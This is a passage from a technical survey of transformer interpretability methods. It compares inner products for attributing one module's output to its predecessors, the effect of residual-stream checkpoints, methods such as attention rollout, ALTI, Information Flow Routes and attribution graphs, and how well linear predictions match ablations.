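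They also measured how far G is from the dot product. In GPT-2 Small, where they computed G exactly, the closest multiple of the identity matrix had a relative error of about 98% or more at each of four layers. The effective rank, roughly the number of directions that carry substantial weight, had a median of 18 out of 768 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it was between 3 and 6 out of 4,096. The Llama and Qwen figures come from the 50-direction approximation, which can't give an effective rank above 50, but they are far enough below that limit to suggest that G's weight really is concentrated in a few directions.

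The steering results give some evidence that these directions are the right ones. Wang and colleagues changed verb forms, such as "run" to "runs", and measured how much the relative probabilities of unrelated tokens shifted. They then replaced G with the identity matrix, keeping the effect on the target the same. The median shift in unrelated tokens was 1.30 times as large with the identity in GPT-2 Small, 1.79 times in Llama-3-8B and 2.45 times in Qwen3-8B. The figures for the two 8B models cover early and middle layers. About three quarters of the way through those models, the difference was no longer significant. The experiments only tested steering with three verb forms, so they support G as a measure of what affects the prediction but don't test it on shares.

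A Fisher share also ignores most of what a successor writes, because the metric has so few effective directions. It is defined for one next-token prediction, so it misses anything the successor writes for later positions to read, unless the analyst also sums the metric over the predictions at those positions. When the model assigns nearly all probability to one next token, G is close to zero. The scale of G cancels in a single share, but a ratio of means over many tokens gives such predictions almost no weight.

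Like the Jacobian, G is reliable only for small changes. In a synthetic model, Wang and colleagues took steps whose median size was at least 82 times the radius within which they could guarantee the KL approximation. Their steering direction still had a cosine of at least 0.997 with the exact optimum. This supports using G for steering, but a share uses the product G m_k, which they did not test.

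### The Local Interaction Basis

An earlier attempt to weight directions by their downstream effect used the next layer instead of the final prediction. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, were looking for a coordinate system in which each axis is a meaningful feature and features in neighbouring layers interact sparsely. They work backwards from the last layer:

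1. Collect a layer's activations over a dataset, drop the directions with almost no variance and whiten the rest.
2. Compute the Jacobians from this layer to the features already found in the next one, for every data point.
3. Stack the Jacobians into one tall matrix and find its singular vectors, which are the directions to which the next layer is most and least sensitive.
4. Use those directions as the new axes, drop the ones with almost no effect, and scale each by its singular value.

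We can turn this basis into an inner product by taking the dot product in the new coordinates. If we multiply the steps out, the whitening in step 1 cancels against the Jacobians in step 2, which are derivatives with respect to the whitened coordinates. What remains, on the directions that were kept, is

M = the average over the data of J^T M' J,

where J is the ordinary Jacobian to the next layer and M' is the next layer's own inner product. Wang and colleagues derive the same recursion for the Fisher metric, but without averaging and with H at the top instead of the identity. The averaged M has the practical advantage of being the same for every token, so all the shares in a study use one standard. It needs Jacobians for a whole dataset at every layer, which Bushnaq and colleagues found expensive enough for transformers that they estimated them by random sampling.

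In two small networks, a transformer trained on modular addition and an MLP trained on CIFAR-10 images, the method isolated more of the computationally relevant features than PCA did. In GPT2-small and Tinystories-1M, a very small language model, the interactions were sometimes sparser than with PCA but still dense, and the features were no easier to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the method in its current form is not applicable to large language models.

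That 2024 result is about the individual axes, but an inner product has no preferred axes, because any rotation of the new coordinates gives the same shares. The failure on language models is therefore not a reason to reject this M, though the successes on small networks give little reason to adopt it.

### Does the share survive a change of basis?

One argument against the dot product is that it depends on arbitrary coordinates. Suppose we multiply every vector in the stream by an invertible matrix R, and adjust all the weights that read from the stream by the inverse of R. If we ignore normalisation, the model computes the same function as before. But the share is now

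(p_jk^T R^T R m_k) / (m_k^T R^T R m_k).

This equals the original share for all vectors only if R^T R is a multiple of the identity, so R must be an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) times a scalar. With R = diag(3, 1), the shares of A and B change from 0.26 and 0.74 to 0.76 and 0.24, exactly as they did with M = diag(9, 1).

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) turn this into a general test in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If two sets of weights compute the same function but give different values for some quantity, that quantity describes the weights and not the function. They classify common measurements by the transformations that preserve them. Rotation preserves both cosines and lengths, but uniform scaling preserves only cosines. The share is in the same class as the cosine because a uniform scale cancels in the ratio.

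Inner products built from covariances or Jacobians pass the test for every invertible R. When the outputs become R m_k, their covariance Σ becomes R Σ R^T, and the factors of R in Σ^−1 cancel those in the vectors. The Jacobians of later layers are multiplied by R^−1, so the factors also cancel for G. They cancel for Cov(γ) too, but not for Cov(γ)^−1 applied to module outputs, which also suggests that the inverse belongs in the inner product between γ vectors.

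Park and colleagues point out that training can't determine a unique inner product, because the loss depends on the final vector and the unembedding only through the token probabilities. So nothing guarantees that the dot product is meaningful.

But normalisation limits which changes of basis preserve the model's function. RMSNorm divides the stream x by a number proportional to its ordinary length. After the change of basis, that number is proportional to the length of R x instead. Unless R multiplies the length of every vector by the same factor, the normalised vector will be off by a factor that varies from input to input, and no fixed weights can correct for that. (RMSNorm's learned weights don't affect this argument, because one can merge them into the next matrix.) So the changes of basis that preserve the function of a model with RMSNorm are essentially the orthogonal ones, and those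 also preserve the dot-product share.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested part of this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They trained a 200-million-parameter transformer with RMSNorm and a single learned scale, then multiplied all its weights by a random rotation. The loss barely changed from about 3.02 nats. This confirms that rotations are allowed, while the algebra rules out other transformations.

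The dot product is less arbitrary than the invariance argument suggests, because RMSNorm uses ordinary length to set the scale of later modules' inputs. That makes the dot-product share well defined, but it doesn't show that the dot product weights directions by their importance. Passing the test doesn't show this for other metrics either, since whitening passes for every R and still inflates noise.

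The defence doesn't extend to vectors inside an attention head. An analyst might want to compare a predecessor's predicted contribution to a head's query with the actual query. If the model doesn't rotate queries and keys by position, we can multiply all the queries by any invertible matrix and all the keys by its transposed inverse without changing any attention score. Yao and colleagues show that no fixed inner product on queries or on keys stays the same under all these changes. The positional rotation in many current models permits fewer changes, but they can still stretch different pairs of coordinates by different amounts, which changes cosines. Yao and colleagues recommend measuring differences between keys with the average of q q^T over the actual queries q, which gives the mean squared change in the attention score. For a predecessor's effect on a query or key, the simplest safe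 choice is to compare contributions to the score itself.

### Outlier coordinates

A well-defined dot product can still be uninformative if a few coordinates are much larger than the rest. Tim Dettmers reported that some coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers reach values up to 20 times those of any other. Elhage and colleagues looked for such outliers in their own model, which had a width of 1,280. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 on a large test batch, and a typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers.

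The dot product squares differences in scale between coordinates. If 20 of the 1,280 coordinates of a successor's output were 20 and the rest were 1, those 20 coordinates would make up 86% of the squared length. The shares would then mostly show which predecessors supplied those coordinates.

It is odd that large values line up with single coordinates, since a model that can be rotated freely should work equally well in any coordinates. Elhage and colleagues ruled out LayerNorm as the cause, because outliers were at least as strong with their version of RMSNorm. They also found strong evidence against rounding errors as the cause by training models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and the outliers disappeared from the stream's coordinates. When all layers shared one rotation, the outliers remained in the coordinates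 the layers used internally. The main remaining candidate was Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts its step size separately for each weight, but they do not claim to have proven that it is the cause.

For shares, an outlier's size matters more than its alignment with the coordinates. Rotating the stream would spread the outlier over many coordinates but leave every dot product unchanged, so the large direction would still dominate. The experiment also doesn't show that such directions are useless. To check how much outliers affect the shares, one can recompute them without the largest coordinates. If an outlier has nearly the same value at every token, the centred share removes most of it. Whitening shrinks outliers that vary but also enlarges noise elsewhere, and the Fisher metric counts them only to the extent that they affect the prediction.

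### Which metric fits which question

| Question about a predecessor | Inner product | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the vector that the successor wrote did it supply? | Dot product, without the mean direction in LayerNorm models | Nothing further |
| How much of the output's variation did it supply, with small and large directions counting equally? | Σ^−1, on centred vectors | Outputs at many tokens, and a cut-off for low variance |
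| Did it make the successor favour one token over another? | u u^T | A choice of tokens |
| How much did it contribute to the successor's direct effect on all token scores? | Cov(γ) | The unembedding matrix |
| How much did it contribute to the successor's effect on this prediction? | G | One forward and one backward product through the later layers |
| How much did it contribute to what the next layer responds to? | Average of J^T M' J | Jacobians over a dataset |

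The dot product is the best default for measuring how much one module contributes to another's output, because that question is about the output itself, not how the model later uses it. It is also the easiest to reproduce. The Fisher metric is the most useful second measurement, since it needs no choice of tokens and no dataset. A predecessor with a large dot-product share and a small Fisher share accounts for much of the successor's output, but in directions that hardly affect the next token. The model may use these directions at later positions or not at all.

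## Residual-stream checkpoints and their effect on credit

Each share links one predecessor to one successor, so a large model has thousands of shares. Adding checkpoints, which are nodes for intermediate states of the residual stream, reduces the number of edges in the graph. A checkpoint merges the embedding and all module outputs so far, so a later module needs one edge to the checkpoint instead of an edge to every predecessor.

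The word "checkpoint" more often means a saved copy of a model's weights from training. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) describes a release with 154 such checkpoints from a single training run. *Low-Memory Neural Network Training* (2019) uses the word in a sense closer to ours, for the outputs of residual blocks that the software stores during training so that it can discard everything in between and recompute it later. Interpretability researchers usually call our nodes "residual stream states", the term used in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

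### How many edges checkpoints save

At one token position, a model with 32 layers has 64 modules, because each layer runs an attention module and then an MLP module. If every module has an edge from the embedding and from each earlier module, the first module has 1 incoming edge, the second has 2 and the last has 64, for a total of 64 × 65 / 2 = 2,080 edges.

With a checkpoint after each layer, the attention module has one incoming edge, from the previous checkpoint. The MLP module has two, from that checkpoint and the attention module. The new checkpoint has three, from the previous checkpoint and both modules. That makes 6 edges per layer and 192 in total, half of which lead into checkpoints. The reduction is larger if each attention head is a separate module. With 32 heads per layer, as in Llama 3.1 8B, the number of edges falls from 542,224 to 3,168.

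The spacing of the checkpoints determines how many pairs of modules keep a direct edge. The table treats each attention layer as one module.

| Checkpoints | Edges | Module pairs with a direct edge |
|---|---|---|
| After every module | 192 | 0 |
| After every layer | 192 | 32 |
| After every 4 layers | 360 | 224 |
| After every 8 layers | 612 | 480 |
| After every 16 layers | 1,122 | 992 |
| None | 2,080 | 2,016 |

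The main reason to use checkpoints is that people can't read a graph with thousands of edges. Checkpoints save little computation, mainly some quick dot products. Each successor needs only one backward pass for all its predecessors, so the backward work for all 64 is about the same as for a single pass through the whole model.

### Vectors pass through a checkpoint, but shares do not

Let c be a checkpoint and module k a successor that reads it directly. Since c is the sum of the embedding and the predecessors' outputs, and J_k is linear,

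J_k c = J_k x_0 + (the sum of J_k m_j over all predecessors in c).

The same holds for a frozen linearisation, so merging loses nothing as long as the analyst keeps the separate vectors.

The problem arises when each edge stores only a number. To find a predecessor's credit through the checkpoint, one then has to multiply the predecessor's share in the checkpoint by the checkpoint's share in the successor.

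In the example, A writes (3, 0) and B writes (0, 1), so the checkpoint is (3, 1), with a squared length of 10. A's share in it is 9/10 and B's is 1/10. The successor reads nothing else, so the checkpoint's share in its output is 1. Multiplying the shares gives credits of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. But the successor's output is (0.6, 1), and the direct shares in it are 0.26 for A and 0.74 for B. The checkpoint therefore reverses the ranking, and checking the totals would not detect this, because both pairs add up to 1.

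The shares in the checkpoint are the same whichever module reads it. If a different successor multiplied the stream by diag(0, 1), nothing A writes could affect that successor. A's direct share would be 0, but multiplication would still give A 0.9. The product therefore can't show which predecessors a particular successor uses, which is what we want to measure.

To see when the two calculations agree, write g for the vector J_k^T m_k / ‖m_k‖². The direct share is g · m_j. The product of the two shares is

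(m_j · c / ‖c‖²) × (g · c),

which equals g · m_j if we keep only the part of m_j that lies along c. For A, that part is (2.7, 0.9), and its share in the successor's output is 0.9. The rest of A's output, (0.3, −0.9), has a share of −0.64. Adding the two gives the direct share of 0.26.

The calculations agree for a given predecessor if its output lies along the checkpoint c, or if the rest of its output is perpendicular to g. They agree for every possible predecessor only if g points along c. This happens, for instance, when the successor's linear map is a rotation combined with uniform scaling. A trained module has to respond to some directions more than others, so there is no reason to expect this of it.

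A different inner product at the checkpoint would also make them agree. With M = J_k^T J_k, which is diag(0.04, 1) in the example, A's share in the checkpoint becomes 0.36 / 1.36 = 0.26. The same construction carries a later layer's inner product back to an earlier one. But M depends on the successor, so the edge from A to the checkpoint would need a different number for each successor.

A better solution is to merge modules after applying the linear map. One computes p_jk for every predecessor and then adds up the direct shares in each group, such as all modules in layers 1 to 8. The resulting graph can be as small as one with checkpoints.

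### Why the unchanged stream gets most of the credit

Each checkpoint is the previous checkpoint plus the outputs of the modules in between. With a checkpoint after every layer, only two new outputs are added each time, while the previous checkpoint contains the outputs of all earlier modules. The edge from one checkpoint to the next therefore usually has by far the largest share of the credit.

Suppose the embedding and 32 layers each contribute a vector of the same length, all at right angles to one another, so that they contribute equally to the final state. At the final checkpoint, the last layer's share is 1/33, or 3%, and the unchanged stream's is 97%. The stream's share is larger only because it combines the contributions of the embedding and the first 31 layers. Multiplying the stream's shares across checkpoints gives the embedding a credit of 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 32/33 = 1/33, which is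 correct in this special case.

Measurements on real models fit this picture. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B before the attention and MLP modules of every layer, on 1,000 text samples. Individual coordinates were highly correlated from one layer to the next. According to *gears level mental models of transformer interpretability*, a LessWrong post, one direction explains roughly 88% of the variance in a model's residual states for a given prediction, and projecting that direction onto the vocabulary gives the model's final prediction about 77% of the time. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) repeats an observation from earlier work that the last layers often barely update the stream, so early layers determine the prediction. Similarity between successive states doesn't by itself show that early layers determine the prediction, because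 a small change can still matter to a later module or to the final readout.

The spacing of checkpoints changes the result even though the model stays the same. In the example with equal vectors, a checkpoint after every 8 layers lowers the unchanged stream's share in the final state from 97% to 76%, because eight layers now count as new.

Credit also depends on where the checkpoint is placed. Suppose A is everything in the stream before a certain layer, B is that layer's attention output, and the successor is its MLP module. If the checkpoint is between the attention and MLP modules, the attention module gets 0.1 of the MLP module's credit. If the checkpoint is after the MLP module, the attention module keeps its direct edge and gets 0.74. Both placements give the same number of edges, so it's better to place checkpoints after the MLP module.

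### Attention rollout and ALTI

Methods that use residual states as nodes were first used to measure how much each input token contributes to a state several layers later. Attention in the earlier layers mixes information between tokens, so an attention weight in a later layer applies to a position whose state no longer represents only its original token.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed "attention rollout". They average a layer's attention weights over its heads, to get one matrix W with a row and a column for each position. To allow for the unchanged stream, they replace W with

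A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I,

where I is the identity matrix. The credit along a path is the product of its edges, and the total credit between two nodes is the sum over all paths. Multiplying the layers' matrices does both at once.

They tested this on a six-layer model trained to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced one input token at a time with an "unknown" marker and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The rank correlation between this change and the credit from rollout was 0.71 at the last layer, compared with 0.29 for raw attention weights. On a sentiment classifier, they compared both measures with input gradients instead, and both correlations were close to zero (0.13 and 0.09).

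Abnar and Zuidema also tried "attention flow", which treats the attention weights as capacities and computes the maximum flow between two nodes. The flow along a single path is therefore limited by its smallest weight, rather than being the product of its weights. This worked better than rollout in the middle layers of the verb model (0.70 against 0.51 at layer 3) and about equally well at the end. But its computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout. They warn that both methods rest on many simplifying assumptions and would favour early tokens in models that can't attend to later positions, which includes most current language models.

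The fixed factor of 0.5 is a serious weakness. After 32 layers, it would give a path that never leaves the unchanged stream a credit of 0.5^32, less than a billionth, whereas the right value in the example with equal vectors is 1/33.

ALTI, the method in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, replaces the fixed factor with a measurement. It splits the output of an attention layer, including the unchanged stream and the normalisation, into one vector per source token. It then gives each vector the Manhattan distance score described earlier, partly because this distance is less sensitive to outlier coordinates than Euclidean length. As in rollout, multiplying the layers' matrices gives each input token's credit.

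To test the scores, the researchers removed the most important tokens and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer fell. For BERT on short film reviews, the average drop was 0.317 with ALTI, 0.223 with the best gradient-based method and 0.074 with rollout. The drop was 0.174 with a method that multiplies the matrices in the same way but scores vectors by length. ALTI also caused the largest drop in all five other combinations of model and dataset.

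So multiplying scores through checkpoints can work well for ranking input tokens. But ALTI doesn't treat modules as separate nodes or score the MLP layers, so these results don't show that multiplication divides credit correctly between modules.

### Information Flow Routes

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) uses the distance score to build graphs of decoder models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2. Each layer has two nodes per token position, one for the residual stream after attention and one for the stream after the MLP. The edges into a node are the vectors that add up to it. The node after the MLP has two incoming edges, the MLP's output and the unchanged stream. The node after attention has one edge for the unchanged stream and one for each pair of head and source position. The vectors for these pairs are computed with the attention weights and normalisation scales frozen.

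If a node is the sum y = z_1 + … + z_m, the importance of an edge is

proximity(z_j, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z_j − y‖₁, 0),

importance(z_j, y) = proximity(z_j, y) / (the sum of proximity(z_i, y) over all i),

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The algorithm works from the top of the model downwards:

1. Run the model once and store its internal states.
2. Start at the final state of the position that makes the prediction.
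3. Compute the importance of every edge into the current node. For attention, add up the importance over all heads that read from the same source position.
4. Keep the edges whose importance exceeds a threshold τ.
5. Move to the nodes at the other ends of those edges and repeat until no nodes are left.

The experiments use thresholds between 0.01 and 0.04. They also drop individual heads below the threshold and rescale the rest before adding up the heads in step 3, though this made no significant difference.

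The algorithm compares each edge with τ separately, whereas rollout and ALTI multiply values along a path. It therefore keeps an edge that is important to a node the search has reached, regardless of how much of the prediction depends on that node. This avoids the very small numbers that come from multiplying over many layers, but it doesn't prevent the loss of information at a checkpoint. In the checkpoint (3, 1), A has an importance of 0.75 and B has 0.25, but applying the same score directly to the successor's output gives A 0.375 and B 0.625. With a threshold of 0.3, the algorithm would keep A and drop B, even though B supplied more of what the successor wrote.

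The treatment of MLP layers has a similar limitation. The edge is the MLP's actual output, so it needs no linear approximation. But the algorithm then moves to the MLP's whole input state, so the graph can't show which earlier modules caused that output.

The score also favours the unchanged stream. At a node after an MLP, the MLP's proximity equals the increase it caused in the stream's Manhattan length, or zero if the length didn't increase. Suppose the stream is (3, 1) and the MLP writes (−1, 0), which leaves (2, 1). The MLP's importance is 0 and the unchanged stream's is 1. Their dot-product shares would be −0.4 and 1.4, and the negative share at least shows that the MLP removed something. The recursion by Chen and colleagues avoids checkpoints by passing credit to individual modules.

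Ferrando and Voita compared their graphs with circuits that other researchers had found in GPT-2 small by patching. On the indirect object identification task, the graphs consisted largely of the known heads. Several other heads appeared in nearly every graph, but most of these weren't specific to the task, since they also appeared for control sentences with three different names. Their method processed 50 examples in 5 seconds, while an automated patching method took 8 minutes.

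Information Flow Routes also argues that patching depends too much on the choice of control. In the task with phrases like "lasted from the year 17YY to the year 17", the right answer is any number greater than YY. The original study's control sentences used 01 for YY. In Information Flow Routes' graphs, the relevant heads were just as important with 01, presumably because the model still has to find a number greater than 1. They were less important with 00. This is a good reason to check the control sentences, but it also applies to Information Flow Routes when the method is used contrastively.

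Ferrando and Voita's method needs no control sentences, so they could run it on ordinary text. They ran Llama 2 7B on 1,000 web sentences and found that attention heads and MLP layers were generally more active in the lower layers, but that the last MLP layer was highly important. So at least one of the last layers changed the residual stream considerably in this model, which contradicts the claim that the last layers barely update it.

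For one group of tokens, almost all of them the first full stop in a text, every module outside the first and last few layers had an importance near zero, and the graph followed the unchanged stream. Later tokens attended to this full stop much as they attend to the beginning-of-text token. The modules may still have written something at that position, because importance is relative to the length of the stream vector, and a very long vector would also produce near-zero scores.

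### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, describes graphs whose nodes are mostly "features", units that are active on few tokens and often have a recognisable meaning. Three features in one graph, for example, respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The graphs don't use residual states as nodes.

The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers. Each feature has one encoder vector, which reads the residual stream at one layer, and a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and each later one. The dot product of the encoder vector and the stream is the feature's "preactivation". If the preactivation exceeds a threshold, it becomes the feature's activation; otherwise the activation is zero. The feature writes its activation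 times the corresponding decoder vector to each layer's output.

This reproduction is imperfect. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and the error for Claude 3.5 Haiku was 21.7%. When the 18-layer model's transcoder completely replaced the MLP layers, the most likely next token was the same as the original model's on 50% of test prompts. To analyse a prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add whatever the features missed back in as "error nodes", which makes the outputs match exactly. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because their origin is unexplained. The remaining nodes are the token embeddings and the logits of likely next tokens.

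They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation scales. The edge from feature s to feature t is then

edge(s → t) = a_s × (the sum over ℓ of e_t^T J_ℓ d_{s,ℓ}).

Here a_s is the activation of s, d_{s,ℓ} is its decoder vector for layer ℓ, and e_t is the encoder vector of t. The sum runs from the layer of s to the layer before t. J_ℓ is a frozen Jacobian that maps a vector in the residual stream at layer ℓ to the input of t. It treats the outputs of the MLPs in between as constants, so it includes only paths through attention heads and the unchanged stream.

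J_ℓ is the sum over all such paths. At each layer, a path either stays in the stream, which multiplies the vector by the identity, or goes through an attention head, which multiplies it by the attention weight and the head's value and output matrices. Even with only one head per layer and one token position, ten layers have 2^10 = 1,024 paths, but one backward pass from t gives their sum without listing them. The vectors pass through every intermediate residual state intact, so the edges avoid the loss caused by multiplying shares.

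The incoming edges of a feature add up to its preactivation. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts attribution graphs to diffusion models, accounts for constants explicitly. Its edges add up to the preactivation minus an "effective bias" that doesn't depend on the input. No predecessor gets credit for this bias, as with the bias terms of a frozen linearisation.

An edge covers only direct effects. To include influence through other features, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If W is the matrix of these numbers, the total influence over paths of any length is

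W + W² + W³ + … = (I − W)^−1 − I.

This method multiplies numbers along paths, but its nodes are features rather than checkpoints. A feature's activation is a single number, and everything the feature writes is proportional to it. If s supplies a third of t's activation, it also supplies a third of every contribution t makes. Signed shares would therefore multiply exactly within the frozen model. Taking absolute values loses this property. For instance, if two inputs contribute +3 and −2 to a feature with an activation of 1, their signed shares are 3 and −2, but their influence scores are 0.6 and 0.4. The scores are useful for ranking nodes, but they don't measure how much of an output each node contributes.

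Ameisen and colleagues use the ranking to make the graphs readable. They keep only the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the logits, and then only the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

Connecting features directly across layers also shortens the graphs. The average path from an embedding to a logit had length 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in layer 1. Such chains may exist because the norm of the residual stream grows with depth in many models, so old information has to be amplified to remain readable after normalisation. But a shorter graph may omit steps that the model takes.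 In the same example, the cross-layer graph didn't show that Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced one another from layer to layer.

The influence scores agree fairly well with interventions. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in turn and measured how later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the predicted influence was 0.72. The test kept attention weights frozen, so it doesn't cover effects that work by changing them. It also mainly tests indirect influence, because a direct edge is almost certain to pass when attention is frozen.

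Frozen attention is the main gap in these graphs. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows edges from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but not why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues suggest splitting attention scores between pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side, but the number of pairs grows quadratically. Error nodes can limit the graphs just as much. When a request for malware was disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

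Training the transcoder takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100 graphics card for a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version with more features. The graphs are also slower to compute than Information Flow Routes. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to Gemma 3, a graph of at most 7,500 features for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on one H100.

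### Which design to use

Information Flow Routes are useful for finding which token positions contributed to a prediction, which heads moved the information, and how this differs between kinds of text. Because they need no training and only one forward pass, they are practical for thousands of sentences and for models without a transcoder. They are poorly suited to finding what an MLP layer responded to or which modules oppose each other.

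Attribution graphs are better for finding the intermediate steps behind a particular answer. Their direct edges have signs and can span many layers, so they can show that one feature suppressed another much later in the model. But they need a good transcoder, and they explain little when the crucial step is deciding where to attend.

*Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* takes an approach between the two by splitting each checkpoint into features. The nodes are features of the stream at different layers, and the edges come from removing one feature at a time and recording what changes in a later layer. This keeps more information about direction than a single node does, but it still merges the contributions of the modules that wrote each feature.

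To measure how much one whole module contributes to another, it is better to compute the direct share of every predecessor and do any grouping after the linear map. The two main designs don't give this share. Information Flow Routes merges the predecessors before the successor reads them. In an attribution graph, a cross-layer feature can write to the outputs of many MLP layers, so its edges don't belong to a single predecessor.

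## How well linear predictions match interventions

A predecessor's share describes its contribution to an output the successor has already produced. It takes separate evidence to show that removing a predecessor with a large share would change that output a lot.

### Reproducing an output and predicting a change

A frozen linearisation returns the successor's output at the recorded input by construction, which is why Golden's detached Jacobian matched whole models to within rounding error. To see how little this says about removal, ignore biases and write the successor as f_k(x) = A(x) x, where A(x) is the frozen map computed at x. Then

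f_k(x_k) − f_k(x_k − m_j) = A(x_k) m_j + [A(x_k) − A(x_k − m_j)] (x_k − m_j).

The left side is the actual change. The first term on the right is the predicted contribution, and the second is the prediction error. The error depends on the frozen map at x_k − m_j, an input the successor never received in the recorded run, so a perfect match at x_k does not limit its size. The error is zero if removing m_j leaves every normalisation scale, attention weight and gate unchanged.

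The Jacobian gives the correct rate of change at x_k, but that rate may change between x_k and x_k − m_j.

### Testing the prediction directly

To test the linear prediction directly, one removes a fraction α of the predecessor's output, keeps all other modules at their recorded outputs, and reruns only the successor. One then compares the predicted change, α J_k m_j, with the actual change, f_k(x_k) − f_k(x_k − α m_j), for several values of α between 0 and 1. The same test works for a frozen map.

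Two numbers summarise each comparison. The cosine similarity measures how closely the predicted and actual changes align in direction. The relative error is the length of the difference between them, divided by the length of the actual change. Both are needed because a prediction that points in the right direction but is twice as long as the actual change has a cosine of 1 and a relative error of 1. Predicting no change would also give a relative error of 1.

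The table shows the test applied to A from the running example. The stream is (3, 1), and the successor applies RMSNorm and then multiplies by diag(0.2, 1).

| Fraction of A removed | Jacobian: cosine | Jacobian: relative error | Frozen scale: cosine | Frozen scale: relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.96 |

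The frozen map reproduces the output exactly, but its predictions here are about as bad as predicting no change. The Jacobian reproduces none of the output, because its contributions from A and B cancel, but it predicts the direction of the change almost exactly. Both maps predict the effect of removing B completely well, with relative errors of 0.10 for the Jacobian and 0.03 for the frozen map, because B hardly affects the scale.

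Small values of α can also be used to check the code. For a smooth successor, the Jacobian's relative error should shrink in proportion to α, as long as the predicted change isn't zero. If it doesn't, the derivative is probably wrong or the arithmetic is too imprecise to subtract two nearly equal outputs. A frozen map generally fails this check because it omits part of the derivative by design.

### One neuron

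Suppose an MLP successor has a single ReLU neuron. Predecessor P adds 4 to the neuron's input and predecessor Q subtracts 3, so the input and the activation are both 1. The ReLU's slope at this input is 1, so the linear approximation credits P with 4 and Q with −3, which add up to the activation.

Removing P lowers the neuron's input to −3 and its activation to 0, so the activation falls by 1 rather than the predicted 4. The prediction is exact until a quarter of P has been removed, when the neuron's input reaches zero. After that, the predicted change keeps growing while the actual change stays at 1, so the relative error rises to 3. The cosine is 1 throughout because the neuron always writes along the same vector. For Q, the prediction is exact because removing it only makes the neuron more active.

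An inactive neuron causes the opposite error. If P subtracts 3 from the neuron's input and Q adds 2, the input is −1, the slope is 0, and the linear approximation assigns zero contribution to both. But removing P raises the activation from 0 to 2. P alone keeps the neuron off, and no linear map based on the slope at the actual input can show that.

GELU and SiLU replace ReLU's sharp corner with a curve, so the errors set in more gradually. Linear predictions fail for a saturated attention softmax much as they do for an inactive ReLU neuron, because the slope is nearly zero even though a large enough change in the input would have a considerable effect.

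### Scale changes, interactions and unusual inputs

In the table above, the error comes entirely from normalisation. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) worked out in *AtP* when freezing the scale reduces this error. They compared the two approximations on a model that only divides a vector by its length, replacing the original vector with a new one. Freezing the scale is exact if the new vector has the same length as the original. It is also better whenever the two vectors are more than 60° apart and the new one is at most twice as long. For a new vector close to the original, it mostly makes the approximation worse.

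Removing A turns the stream by 72°, so by this rule the frozen scale should be more accurate. This holds for the normalisation step alone, where its relative error is 0.58 against the Jacobian's 0.81. But the Jacobian is more accurate for the complete successor, because the successor's weights shrink the coordinate in which the Jacobian's error is largest. An analyst therefore has to test the complete successor, not just its normalisation. Kramár and colleagues expect freezing the scale to help when patching whole residual-stream states but not when patching small components, and they leave the experiments to future work.

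A linear map also assumes that the effects of removing several predecessors add up. In the earlier example of a successor that multiplies A's 3 by B's 1, removing both changes the output by 3, although the separate effects add up to 6. When predecessors are redundant, the effect of removing both can instead be larger than the sum. If two predecessors each add 6 to the same attention score in the two-token example from the section on attention, removing one changes the head's output by only 0.0025, but removing both changes it by 0.5.

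Replacing random subsets of components can show whether such interactions matter. In the version by Kramár and colleagues, each component is included in a subset with a small probability p, either 1% or 3%, and the model runs with the whole subset replaced. A component's estimated effect is the average result when it is in the subset minus the average when it isn't. This recovers the effect of replacing the component alone if effects add, but interactions between pairs of components shift the estimate by p times the sum of that component's interactions.

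As with other ablations, subtracting m_j may give the successor an unnatural input, so a large linearisation error could be due to that input as much as to the nonlinearity of the successor's map. One can instead resample, replacing m_j with the module's output on another prompt, m_j′, and comparing J_k(m_j − m_j′) with the resulting change. The module does actually write m_j′, but the combination of m_j′ with the rest of the stream may still be unusual.

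### Attribution patching and AtP*

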